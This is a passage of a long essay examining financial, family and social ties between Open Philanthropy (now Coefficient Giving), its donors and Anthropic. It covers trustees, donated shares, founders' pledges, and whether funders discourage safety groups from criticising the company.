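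He also worried that having so many safety researchers at one company could, among other dangers, affect people's willingness to speak out against Anthropic. He negotiated terms for his own writing in advance. He needs the company's approval to publish about his work there, but can otherwise write what he likes as long as he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. Those terms are generous, though they let Anthropic block him from publishing on the subject he will know best.

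A reader asked Carlsmith why he was taking any shares in Anthropic, given that his judgement could affect whether it trains or releases a model. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He said he would take the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security, freedom and family, and might give them up later.

The post is hard to read as flattery, and it shows that Anthropic will employ someone who says such things. It is weaker evidence about people who don't yet have a job there, such as a young researcher hoping for an interview. Carlsmith already had the offer and a considerable reputation when he published it, and he had first shown it to communications staff at both organisations.

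People who leave Open Philanthropy don't always go to an AI company. Among Carlsmith's former colleagues, Lukas Finnveden went to Redwood Research and Tom Davidson went to Forethought, a research nonprofit.

### Seats on Anthropic's board and its trust

Muehlhauser had in some ways a more serious conflict of interest than Karnofsky's marriage, although far fewer people mention it. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, after running MIRI, and its staff page credits him with leading its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. He was also a director of Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public mission and the interests of people it affects. He owed duties to the company while choosing which groups to fund to work out how governments should regulate companies like it.

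He stepped down in May 2024, citing a conflict with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. Some people who follow Anthropic closely thought this was a mistake. One argued that the board seat was worth more than his grantmaking job, and that if wanting strong regulation conflicted with being a director, something must be wrong at Anthropic. But a conflict could arise even at a company that welcomed regulation. Two versions of a rule might be equally good for safety but affect Anthropic's sales very differently. As a director, he would have had a duty to consider those sales while funding the experts on both sides.

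Another commenter doubted that there was much to resign over. They had the impression that Open Philanthropy funded little direct policy work, and that what it did fund was mostly acceptable to Anthropic, such as research on testing models and money for NIST, the American standards agency. The commenter meant this to be reassuring, but a critic could see it as what one would expect if the person in charge of policy grants sat on the company's board. Nobody has published a count of the grants that would show whether the impression was right.

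Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with the power to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's executives picked the first five, all of whom had some link to Open Philanthropy or GiveWell:

- Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy.
- Zach Robinson had been its chief of staff and went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism, which depends heavily on its grants.
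- Jason Matheny ran RAND, a research institute that has received its grants.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell has long supported.

These links mostly gave the funder's circle influence over Anthropic, whereas people usually complain about the reverse. But Matheny and Robinson ran organisations that received Open Philanthropy's money, and as trustees they had taken on responsibility for Anthropic's success as a company with a mission. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Robinson stayed longer, although his organisation runs the EA Forum, where people constantly argue about Anthropic. His role there does not seem to have protected the company, since while he was a trustee, a popular post on the forum accused Anthropic's leaders of being dishonest about their ties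 to effective altruism.

By October 2026 most of these links had ended. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed the trustees as Shah, Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that has also received Open Philanthropy grants. One seat was vacant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the Trust now looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This is disappointing for anyone who wanted safety experts in charge, but it makes the Trust a weaker link between Anthropic and Open Philanthropy.

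Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who left the vacancy, was president of Carnegie when Karnofsky went there in 2024. He became a trustee in January 2026, and in August Anthropic hired him as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. Trustees may not hold shares, but that rule did not prevent him from going to work for the executives he was supposed to help oversee.

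### Money, job prospects and shared beliefs

A marriage, a career move and a fondness for effective altruism influence people in different ways and would need different remedies, but those who complain about these ties tend to list them together as if they were evidence of the same thing.

Family and financial ties create conflicts of interest in the ordinary sense. Selling shares or staying out of a decision can reduce such a conflict, but Karnofsky's marriage would still tie him to Anthropic.

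The prospect of a job at Anthropic is also a conflict of interest, but it is much harder to see because people don't disclose that they might apply there. The attraction can be large. One commenter on Carlsmith's move noted that the fifth-best-paid employee in Open Philanthropy's tax filing earned about $184,000 in 2023, while Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. The commenter withdrew part of the comparison after learning that Open Philanthropy also pays people through a company that does not publish salaries. Researchers at safety groups with no Open Philanthropy money have the same reason to stay on good terms with a possible employer.

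Sharing a belief with Anthropic is not a conflict of interest, because it gives someone no second interest to compete with their judgement. A grantmaker who thinks that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that the world is safer with a cautious company among the leaders, will probably think well of Anthropic. Her employer pays her to make that judgement, and she cannot recuse herself from it. Similarly, a doctor who thinks that vaccines work has no conflict of interest when she assesses a new one, though she would have one if she owned shares in the manufacturer.

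The founders of Anthropic and Open Philanthropy shared many beliefs before Anthropic was founded. Daniela Amodei has said that her brother was a fan of GiveWell in 2007 or 2008, and he was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away a portion of one's income. She now says she does not identify with the term "effective altruism" and considers it a bit outdated. Many effective altruists found this hard to accept because she is married to Karnofsky.

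Because of this history, shared beliefs about AI could explain both the funder's ties to Anthropic and its staff's good opinion of the company. The staff are friends with Anthropic's founders, some go to work there, and they think the company is more responsible than its rivals. An outsider could easily conclude that the friendships and jobs produced the good opinion, but people who already agreed about AI would also have made friends, moved between the same organisations and approved of one another's work. If the staff also preferred grantees who shared their beliefs, the result would be a selection effect, not self-censorship.

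The two explanations can be told apart when Anthropic does something that the shared beliefs condemn, such as loosening a safety commitment. People who supported the company because of their beliefs should then turn against it, while people with a stake in it have a reason to excuse it. An Anthropic employee who identifies with effective altruism pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from effective altruists. So the movement's beliefs do not guarantee agreement with Anthropic, and a funder that wanted grantees hostile to the company could easily find them.

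In practice, the interests also shape the beliefs. In the discussion of Carlsmith's shares, another Anthropic employee said that their own equity affected their thinking far less than their social circle, their secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know. Someone replied that people are poor judges of what influences them, which is fair. But if the employee is even partly right, making everyone sell their shares would leave most of the bias.

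Karnofsky complained that some readers infer his opinions from his marriage, concluding that he must agree with Anthropic on a particular issue or want a particular person to take a job there. He said such inferences were unreliable and had been wrong in more than one case. He also apologised for having seemed to dismiss the conflict, and said he had not meant that it had no effect on his views.

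He is right about particular issues. Married people disagree, and what he has written about a bill is a better guide to his view of it than his marriage is. But he did not describe the cases in which people had guessed wrong, so outsiders cannot check them. He could also oppose Anthropic on several issues and still be a little more generous to it on average because of the marriage.

The defence also works better for his essays than for the grants he oversaw. Karnofsky asked readers to consider his arguments on their merits and decide for themselves how much to discount them. Readers can do that with an essay, but not with a proposal that Open Philanthropy turned down in 2022, because there is usually no published argument to examine.

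As further evidence of his independence, he said in 2024 that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of his wife's shares. The claim about the shares may be true, but it is hard to verify, because strict rules can hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. Many people also believe that AI firms talk about extinction because it is good for business.

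In 2024 he was promoting a framework in which developers commit in advance to stop if their safeguards fall behind what their models can do. In a later interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic and said that, as head of an AI company, he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would first ask whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act. This position gives a company more room to continue than the earlier framework did. He may have concluded that a company stopping alone would achieve nothing, which is a respectable argument, or his colleagues or his family's stake may have influenced him. The marriage is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it cannot show which explanation is right.

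## Anthropic shares as a source of money for safety groups

Moskovitz and Tuna had a stake in Anthropic too. It bears more directly on grants than Karnofsky's marriage does, because Moskovitz and Tuna still decide whether to fund what Coefficient Giving recommends. They were among Anthropic's first investors in 2021, when it raised $124 million from a group that included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz was also a board observer, so he could attend board meetings but not vote.

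The couple transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025, before the company went public, according to a New York Times story excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, said they did this so they would not personally profit from selling the stock. He declined to name the nonprofit.

### Who holds the shares, and how many

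Levine has not named the nonprofit, so grantees have to guess how much the shares matter to them. The shares may end up paying for AI safety grants if the nonprofit is Good Ventures or one of the organisations that carry Coefficient Giving's name, but if it is a charity that has nothing to do with AI, Anthropic's share price will hardly affect safety groups through this route.

Public documents may not show for a while which safety groups have money from Anthropic shares. An American prospectus has to name shareholders who own more than 5 per cent of a class of voting stock or who are selling in the offering, so it could omit a nonprofit that owned less and kept its shares. Private foundations have to publish their investments and the names of their large donors in their tax returns, but public charities and social welfare organisations can keep donors' names from the public.

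The size of the stake is also uncertain. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates that the couple invested $20–50 million and came to own between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent of the company. The upper end would exceed the stake of about 1.4 per cent that Lichtenberg calculated for each co-founder.

According to the same site, Moskovitz moved a $500 million portion of the stake to a nonprofit in November 2025. Levine's account differs on both the date and whether the couple gave up the whole stake. If they transferred only a portion, they could still make a private fortune from the rest. Levine's version is the better evidence because he speaks for the couple, although he has an interest in how the transfer looks. The $500 million estimate also fits his date. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s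 $81 billion IPO*), and 0.8 per cent of that is $492 million. The estimate may be a rough value for the whole stake at the time of the transfer.

Anthropic's valuation has grown about 24-fold since early 2025, to roughly $1.5 trillion at the listing. Shares worth $500 million in early 2025 would now be worth at most $12 billion, and probably a good deal less, because Anthropic has issued many new shares to later investors and employees.

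### What the transfer removed and what it left

If the couple gave up the whole stake, they removed the simplest kind of conflict of interest, because they no longer make money when Anthropic's share price rises or lose money when a damaging report on the company comes out.

Moskovitz and Tuna may have kept some control over the shares they gave away. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million of his shares into donor-advised funds, and Lichtenberg found that Amodei still votes them, although he no longer owns them. Nobody has said whether Moskovitz and Tuna can vote their donated shares, choose the nonprofit's directors or suggest where its money goes.

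The transfer also leaves a possible institutional conflict. If the nonprofit uses the shares to pay for grants, a higher share price means more grants, which people who care about AI safety or malaria have good reason to want. This incentive doesn't require greed, and it may be harder to resist than a personal financial incentive, because a grantmaker who hopes Anthropic's shares rise can truthfully tell herself that she is thinking of other people.

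The strength of the pull depends on the amounts. Suppose the nonprofit owns $10 billion of Anthropic shares and nothing else, makes grants only for AI safety, and pays out 5 per cent of its assets each year, roughly the legal minimum for an American private foundation. It would give away $500 million a year. If the share price fell by 20 per cent and stayed there, the stake would be worth $8 billion and the yearly grants would drop to $400 million.

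| Event | Loss in the value of the stake | Loss in yearly grants |
|---|---|---|
| The share price falls by 20 per cent | $2 billion | $100 million |
| The share price falls by 1 per cent | $100 million | $5 million |
| The whole field's work makes a 20 per cent fall 10 percentage points more likely | $200 million (expected) | $10 million (expected) |
| One group's report makes a 20 per cent fall 0.1 percentage points more likely | $2 million (expected) | $100,000 (expected) |

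A loss of $100 million a year would be substantial, equal to a tenth of what Coefficient Giving's staff expected to move from Good Ventures into AI grants in 2026. But the assumptions behind this figure are close to a worst case. The nonprofit may own less than $10 billion of shares, hold other assets, or spend most of its money on global health. A foundation can also smooth its grants over several years.

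The nonprofit could also sell its shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) says that most of Anthropic's existing shareholders have to hold their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, so the nonprofit will probably be free to sell by mid-May 2027. If it sold them and put the money into a broad mix of investments, its budget would depend far less on Anthropic. If it keeps the shares for years, its directors will have chosen to leave the conflict in place, whatever their reasons.

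### Whether one critic could move the price

A 20 per cent fall is quite realistic. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its advertised range of $70–78. Canelakes reported that they opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, a drop of 21 per cent in three trading sessions. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, described the stock's start as "two whiplash weeks". Quiroz-Gutierrez linked one of the worst days to a broad fall in technology stocks.

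A safety group seems much less likely to cause such a fall. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1 per cent drop is a loss of $15 billion, and even important business news may not lower the value by much more than that. When Anthropic reported slower growth before the listing, with quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, its implied value on prediction markets fell by only about 4 per cent, according to Mowshowitz. He added that the full effect was probably larger, because traders already knew the company had been through a difficult period. Still, a think tank's report on weaknesses in the Responsible Scaling Policy is a much smaller event than a disappointing quarter.

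Jacob Coxon's resignation is a closer comparison. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, left in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Huamani (2026) credited his message with starting conversations across the industry about the speed of AI's growth. Few safety groups get that much attention. Anthropic's record listing went ahead two months later. Anthropic had no public share price in September, so nobody can measure the resignation's effect on it. The company might have sold its shares for more without the resignation, but investors were clearly still willing to buy them.

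A critic is more likely to affect the price by changing what governments do. A group might persuade legislators to restrict AI development, or an outside evaluator might find a flaw that delays an important model. The last row of the table gives a rough estimate of this effect. If one report makes a ruinous law 0.1 percentage points more likely, the expected cost to the nonprofit is $100,000 a year, which is too small next to an AI budget of about $1 billion to give a funder a good financial reason to pressure a grantee.

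The expected loss is larger if one counts the work of every group together. A successful campaign to slow AI down could easily cost Anthropic a fifth of its value, so a funder with Anthropic shares has some financial reason to prefer that safety groups ask for less. But even if one generously assumes that the groups' work raises the chance of such a campaign succeeding by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If money from Anthropic shares softens criticism, the reason is probably loyalty, donors' pride in an investment they believed in, or grantees' belief that the financial motive is stronger than it is.

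### What Moskovitz said on the day of the listing

Moskovitz gave the New York Times a statement for its 19 November story. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said, as Jacobine quoted him. He added that AI was moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

Moskovitz's disappointment seems to stem from what he earlier understood Anthropic's plans to be. In 2022 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art, so that it could study their dangers, without racing ahead of other laboratories. According to one commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not pushing the frontier forward. The commenter asked several Anthropic employees, and some replied that it had never been a formal commitment.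 This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Amodei's statement, and it suggests that Moskovitz thinks Anthropic is not the company he meant to invest in. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the newly public company as losing allies who had helped to build it.

The statement is good evidence that the share price is not what Moskovitz cares about most, since he told the company on its first day of trading to slow down. It also helps grantees, who can now say that Anthropic is moving too fast without wondering whether their main donor disagrees.

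But Moskovitz had little to lose. If he had given away the shares, he no longer had money at stake, and others had already taken the same position. Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down in September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A harder request would be for Anthropic to slow down even if its rivals don't. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus that it will not do this, and that it expects to lose to its competitors unless its AI systems help to build their own successors. Moskovitz did not say whether he wanted Anthropic to slow down first.

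Moskovitz also did not change the incentives of whoever holds the shares now. The nonprofit has more to give away when the share price rises, whatever its donor thinks of Anthropic. And a director whose report accuses Anthropic's leaders of misleading people, or argues that safety-minded investors should never have backed them, cannot infer from Moskovitz's statement that he would take it well.

### The founders' pledges and the employees' shares

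Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is small compared with what people at Anthropic have promised to give away. The seven co-founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their equity. In March 2026 Transformer put the combined pledge at $37.8 billion. The share price then rose, and by the listing the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to the Associated Press's calculation in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

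The founders are not obliged to give the money they pledged. Canelakes found that Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom. They cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year, but each sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million. Together they already have almost $2 billion in cash before tax, slightly more than all funders were expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

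Employees have made firmer commitments. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three for one for long-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in about $53 billion more from the company at a share price of $95. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then the money may move slowly, because many will use donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing it on to working charities.

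The scheme has a cost for other shareholders. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for the giving.

Anthropic itself is becoming a donor. In October 2026 it committed 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic said in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, and it ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. Its main example was helping workers who lose out because of AI. If the fund ever supported groups that monitor Anthropic, the conflict of interest would be much clearer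 than any involving Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic owns the fund outright.

Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, though the sums are very large compared with AI safety budgets. Donors who follow GiveWell's advice will largely fund malaria nets and medicines. Some donors want to help animals, and one founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children. Billionaires also have a long record of giving less than they promise. David Callahan, the founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. He still expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, since they could hardly spend it all.

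### Coefficient Giving and the new money

Berger's estimate of about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy is based on figures from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and assumed that donors would spend a tenth of that, or $37 billion, every year. Berger told Smith this was "four or five Gates Foundations" of annual spending. If donors spent only the 5 per cent a year that foundations have to pay out, the total would be $18.5 billion. OpenAI's postponement of its listing delays some of this spending.

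Berger pointed out that the $40 billion total would be less than a tenth of American giving. It covers every cause, so it is not a forecast of funding for AI safety. But a small share would be enough to transform the field. If 2 per cent went to AI safety, the field would receive $800 million a year, about as much as all funders other than Coefficient Giving combined were expected to provide in 2026.

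Coefficient Giving would like to advise some of these donors. Its new funds suit newly rich engineers with strong views about causes and little free time. When Smith asked how large it might become, Berger said "we have basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors were just a group of individuals. Pollard reported that Berger said in a public discussion in July that the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. He did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

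It has already begun to spend more in anticipation. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing an expectation of much more future funding for that kind of work. So the prospect of new donors has affected at least one budget, though it was in global health, where the work doesn't require criticising Anthropic.

Berger's denial that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation" is fair given where its money has come from. He could also point to cordial relations with the OpenAI Foundation. He told Smith that his staff share notes with it and fund some of the same areas, and that it had hired away one of his colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on AI for preventing and treating disease. But his denial could become much less accurate within a few years if a large share of Coefficient Giving's donors work at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving could make this easier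 to judge by publishing how much it receives from Anthropic's founders and staff, and for which causes.

### Courting donors who have not given yet

Suppose a small research group expects to seek new funding in 2027. Its director knows that thousands of Anthropic employees will be able to donate shares by then, that many of them care about AI safety, and that they talk to one another. She doesn't know which of them might support her group. If she publishes a scathing report on Anthropic, she may put off a few potential donors without ever learning who they were.

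Unlike the usual charge against Coefficient Giving, this worry also applies to groups that take none of its money. A group could start to soften its work well before the first donation arrived, even if no donor behaved badly. People in the field were planning for the money early. In February, Sam Anschell, a senior programme associate at Coefficient Giving, wrote that organisations should expect more press attention if a lot of Anthropic money comes in, and should start investing in "high-integrity conduct" now.

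Anthropic's employees may well have preferences about who gets the money. One EA Forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suit their interests. Transformer expected groups that test models or do alignment research to gain the most. It thought PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to get much, as were groups that campaign against regulation. The likely beneficiaries are therefore groups that worry about AI and are willing to work with Anthropic.

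Anthropic's latest Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky acknowledged on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially close to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer could own no Anthropic shares and still get most of its budget from people who do. Some groups have rules against this. For example, METR, which tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies' executives.

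There are good reasons to doubt that money from Anthropic shares will make safety groups much less critical of the company. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees disagree with one another about the company. Some are worried enough to resign, and others may prefer to fund people who will tell their bosses unwelcome things. Employees of drug companies often donate to critics of the drug industry. A group that becomes known for going easy on Anthropic would also lose credibility with journalists, legislators and donors who have no connection to the company.

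The field has also learned not to count on promised money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and groups that had relied on grants from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, were left short or had to worry about returning what they had received. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists now know not to rely too heavily on one funder. Anthropic's donors are unlikely to lose their money the same way, because the company's wealth comes from a real product, but having several funders protects a group's independence as well as its ability to pay staff.

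One contributor to the EA Forum has proposed two ways to check the worry within five years. If it is justified, money from Anthropic shares should exceed 40 per cent of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI development should grow more slowly than the rest. Both are worth measuring, but neither would show self-censorship. Groups that want binding limits might grow slowly because donors honestly disagree with them, which would be a selection effect, or because they are badly run. To detect self-censorship, someone would have to compare what the same group wrote about Anthropic before and after it began to hope for the money.

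### Tallinn's case for owning the shares

Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic alongside Moskovitz, has given the fullest public defence of investing in a company one fears. People often ask him why he invests in AI if it worries him, and he concedes that the criticism is fair. His policy is roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He gave three reasons for it in an exchange on LessWrong, and noted that Moskovitz has in practice done much the same.

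1. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. If he had refused, Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start.
2. The richer he is, the more he gives away.
3. His giving is more needed if AI progresses quickly, and in that case AI shares will also be worth more.

The third reason responds to Stan's complaint that independent scrutiny depends on AI companies' valuations. Tallinn sees this as an advantage. If AI stalls, the shares will be worth little, but the world will also need fewer people working on AI safety. If AI advances quickly, the money will arrive when it can do the most good.

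Anthropic's shares were hard to sell for years, which delayed the money safety groups could get from them. When asked why his recorded donations were lower than expected, Tallinn cited a shortage of cash as one reason. Safety groups could have used the money while the most capable models were being planned, but much of it will arrive after those models have been released, if it arrives at all.

Another commenter objected to the first reason, thinking that Anthropic would have found it harder to get started without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn was certain it wouldn't have, and thought it might even have sold its shares at a higher price. He thought the founders simply did not want investors who cared mainly about profit to shape their early strategy. He conceded that being able to point to sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit.

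That reply weakens his case a little. If the founders wanted investors who shared their concerns, Tallinn and Moskovitz gave them something that ordinary venture capitalists could not. They may have made Anthropic more careful in its first years, or helped it attract talented people who would otherwise have stayed away from an AI company. Hoffman made much the same point about the grant to OpenAI. Tallinn accepted that he could not be sure whether such investments were good or bad overall. He had discussed the decision at the time with two leading figures at MIRI, and said that a world in which he had declined did not seem obviously better.

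Tallinn also considered a more philosophical objection. Under some theories of rational choice, a person should decide as if choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. A refusal by every investor who fears AI might affect a popular company, even though one investor's refusal would not. Tallinn thought the criticism was fair under those theories. He had in mind Wei Dai, a computer engineer well known on LessWrong who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai replied that he did not rely on such theories because he suspected that very few people reason alike enough for them to apply.

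Dai's own reasons were that he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the danger. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour "in my thoughts and speech".

Tallinn's three reasons are about whether investing makes the world safer, so they don't answer that last concern. Even if he is right about all of them, he could still find it harder to think badly of a company whose success funds his giving. His second reason comes close to describing the conflict of interest. Selling the shares as soon as possible would reduce the conflict, but it would also give up the insurance that makes the policy attractive. Refusing the shares, as Dai did, avoids the conflict altogether but leaves an investor with less to give to the groups that monitor Anthropic.

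## How a funder can discourage criticism without asking for silence

Wei Dai could protect his judgement of Anthropic by declining to invest. A safety group that needs a grant can't refuse money as easily, and it may soften what it says about a company without anyone telling it to.

Open Philanthropy could discourage criticism in four ways. It could ask grantees to hold back, or it could turn down outspoken groups. Grantees could guess at its wishes and censor themselves. Its staff, and people close to them, could also press others to check before speaking. People who have dealt with the funder have complained about all of these except direct requests to hold back.

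### A direct request

An explicit request for silence would be the easiest kind of pressure to prove, because it would leave evidence such as an email, a clause in a grant agreement or a grantee willing to describe the phone call. A sensible funder would therefore avoid making one. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, wrote in a 2024 comment on the site that Open Philanthropy would never state its constraints directly because doing so could backfire publicly. Instead, he wrote, grantees who didn't take the hint would get less and less money.

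Neither Habryka nor Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy asked critics to go easy on OpenAI or Anthropic. This is some evidence that it made no such request, because it has apparently been blunt about other matters and word got out. Another LessWrong commenter recalled that it made demands about who could hold power or teach at the Atlas Fellowship, an education programme, and that it openly said it gave MIRI a third of the full amount for signalling reasons.

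### Turning down outspoken groups

An outsider trying to show that a funder punishes critics by refusing them money would need a list of everyone who applied. They would then have to find that critics of a company were rejected more often than equally competent groups that had not criticized it. Coefficient Giving publishes the grants it makes but not the applications it rejects, so the public evidence consists of what rejected applicants say.

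Elmore makes the most direct accusation. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a post raising money for 2026, she wrote that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause in AI development, either as a policy or as a cause to campaign for. She now believes its staff lied to her to serve Anthropic's interests. In an earlier post, *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she said more vaguely that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". The two explanations are compatible, but she did not say what she had learned that pointed to Anthropic.

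Cost was probably not the obstacle, since her group had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, but a funder could have had other doubts. One Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure what to make of PauseAI. The employee liked a protest where campaigners gave Meta's staff copies of a policy paper, but worried that calling for a pause might backfire with the experts who advise policymakers. The employee also thought activists sometimes overstated their claims. Someone with no connection to Anthropic could easily hold these views, but someone with friends there might find them a little more persuasive than they should.

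Elmore has also said that her funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn invested in Anthropic at the same time as Moskovitz and Tuna. So at least one early investor in the company has helped pay for a campaign to halt its work, and a financial tie to Anthropic does not by itself explain why another funder refused.

Outsiders often guess wrongly about why a funder refused a grant. One EA Forum commenter thought that funding AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps people start safety research, would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy because of a leader's public stances. Eli Rose, who led the team that evaluated the camp, replied that its leaders' involvement in protests by Stop AI, a more disruptive group than PauseAI, had not been a factor in the decision. The denial comes from the funder, but Rose, unlike the commenter, had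 read the application.

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the American government for ambitious AI laws, shut down after failing to get money from Open Philanthropy and most of the other likely donors. One of its founders said that despite several conversations he was still confused about why. The funders that turned it down included MIRI, whose leaders want AI development stopped and have no wish to protect Anthropic. He suspected that the funders had read too much into his co-founder's early departure, partly because they had no formal criteria for judging grants. When funders don't explain their decisions, though, other groups rely on whatever explanation circulates, and a rumour that critics lose funding can discourage criticism as much as a policy of refusing to fund them.

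### Guessing what the funder wants

Self-censorship would show up mainly as differences between a group's drafts and its published work, or between its staff's private and public opinions. The commenter who described the MIRI grant said that Open Philanthropy often gave no reasons even to its grantees, so predicting who would get money depended on a sense of what was in fashion.

Habryka mainly describes this kind of guessing. He wrote that people who wanted to keep their grants had to avoid seeming like a public-relations risk. They needed a reputation for "good judgement" in their public statements, and they could not say weird or controversial things, annoy the funder's potential allies or seem likely to turn against it politically.

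Habryka thought OpenAI had become safe to criticise, because the fight over Altman's dismissal in 2023 had destroyed any relationship Open Philanthropy might have wanted to preserve. He considered criticising Anthropic "slightly risky". In his view, Open Philanthropy would see poor judgement in a grantee who told the company that it was harming the world or should stop, but would accept one who mixed praise with criticism and avoided a controversial overall verdict. He added that even the harsher criticism would mostly not cause a panic. He believed that Open Philanthropy used to be much worse about this and that its concern for reputation did more damage elsewhere.

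This is a milder charge than Elmore's. Habryka also labelled his comment as speculation about people who take care to keep their actions deniable, although he was confident of the broad trends. Later events cast doubt on at least one of his guesses. He thought, though he stressed that he was quite unsure, that Redwood Research probably could not get Open Philanthropy's money if it tried. About a year later Redwood received its $36 million, though Open Philanthropy may have changed in between.

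Habryka has a grievance as well. In 2023 his organisation received $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory projects, plus a final $370,000 "exit grant" for its other work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023). By the time he wrote the comment, he said Lightcone could not get any money from Open Philanthropy. Losing funding gives him a reason to think badly of the funder, but it also frees him to talk. Current grantees know more about the pressure they are under, but if he is right, they are also the least likely to describe it.

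Open Philanthropy's money is also only one of several things that could discourage people from criticising AI companies. *Akash's Shortform* lists it alongside the companies' soft power in the San Francisco Bay Area, the hope of working for one of them, and the subjectivity of "good judgement", which makes people afraid to contradict prevailing views. Akash found it easier to criticise the companies after spending time in London and Washington, among people with fewer ties to them. If these other pressures matter, a group could replace all its Open Philanthropy funding and still withhold criticism.

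The creator of AI Lab Watch, which evaluates AI companies' safety practices, disagreed about Open Philanthropy and was "pretty sure" that it liked good criticism of the companies. Senior people in the field had also given the creator overwhelmingly positive feedback. Akash replied that scoring companies category by category did not really threaten them, least of all Anthropic, which was in the lead. Akash thought people were less welcoming to critics who rejected the whole idea of responsible scaling policies or wanted to take their case to policymakers.

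The pressure that Akash and Habryka describe affects what kind of criticism people make. A grantee could safely say that Anthropic's testing was inadequate, but would hesitate to say that the company should not exist. Akash and Habryka could therefore both be right even if grantees criticise Anthropic every week, and counting critical statements would not show whether they are.

### Advice to check first

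A second commenter, replying to Habryka's account, complained instead of an "intellectual monoculture" around Open Philanthropy and pressure to "stay in line". The commenter said people were expected to check with others before they said or did anything, and that the funder's circle criticised action much more readily than inaction. The same commenter did not object to networking, finding common ground or avoiding offence, and thought some of Habryka's circle were too quick to call such things deceptive.

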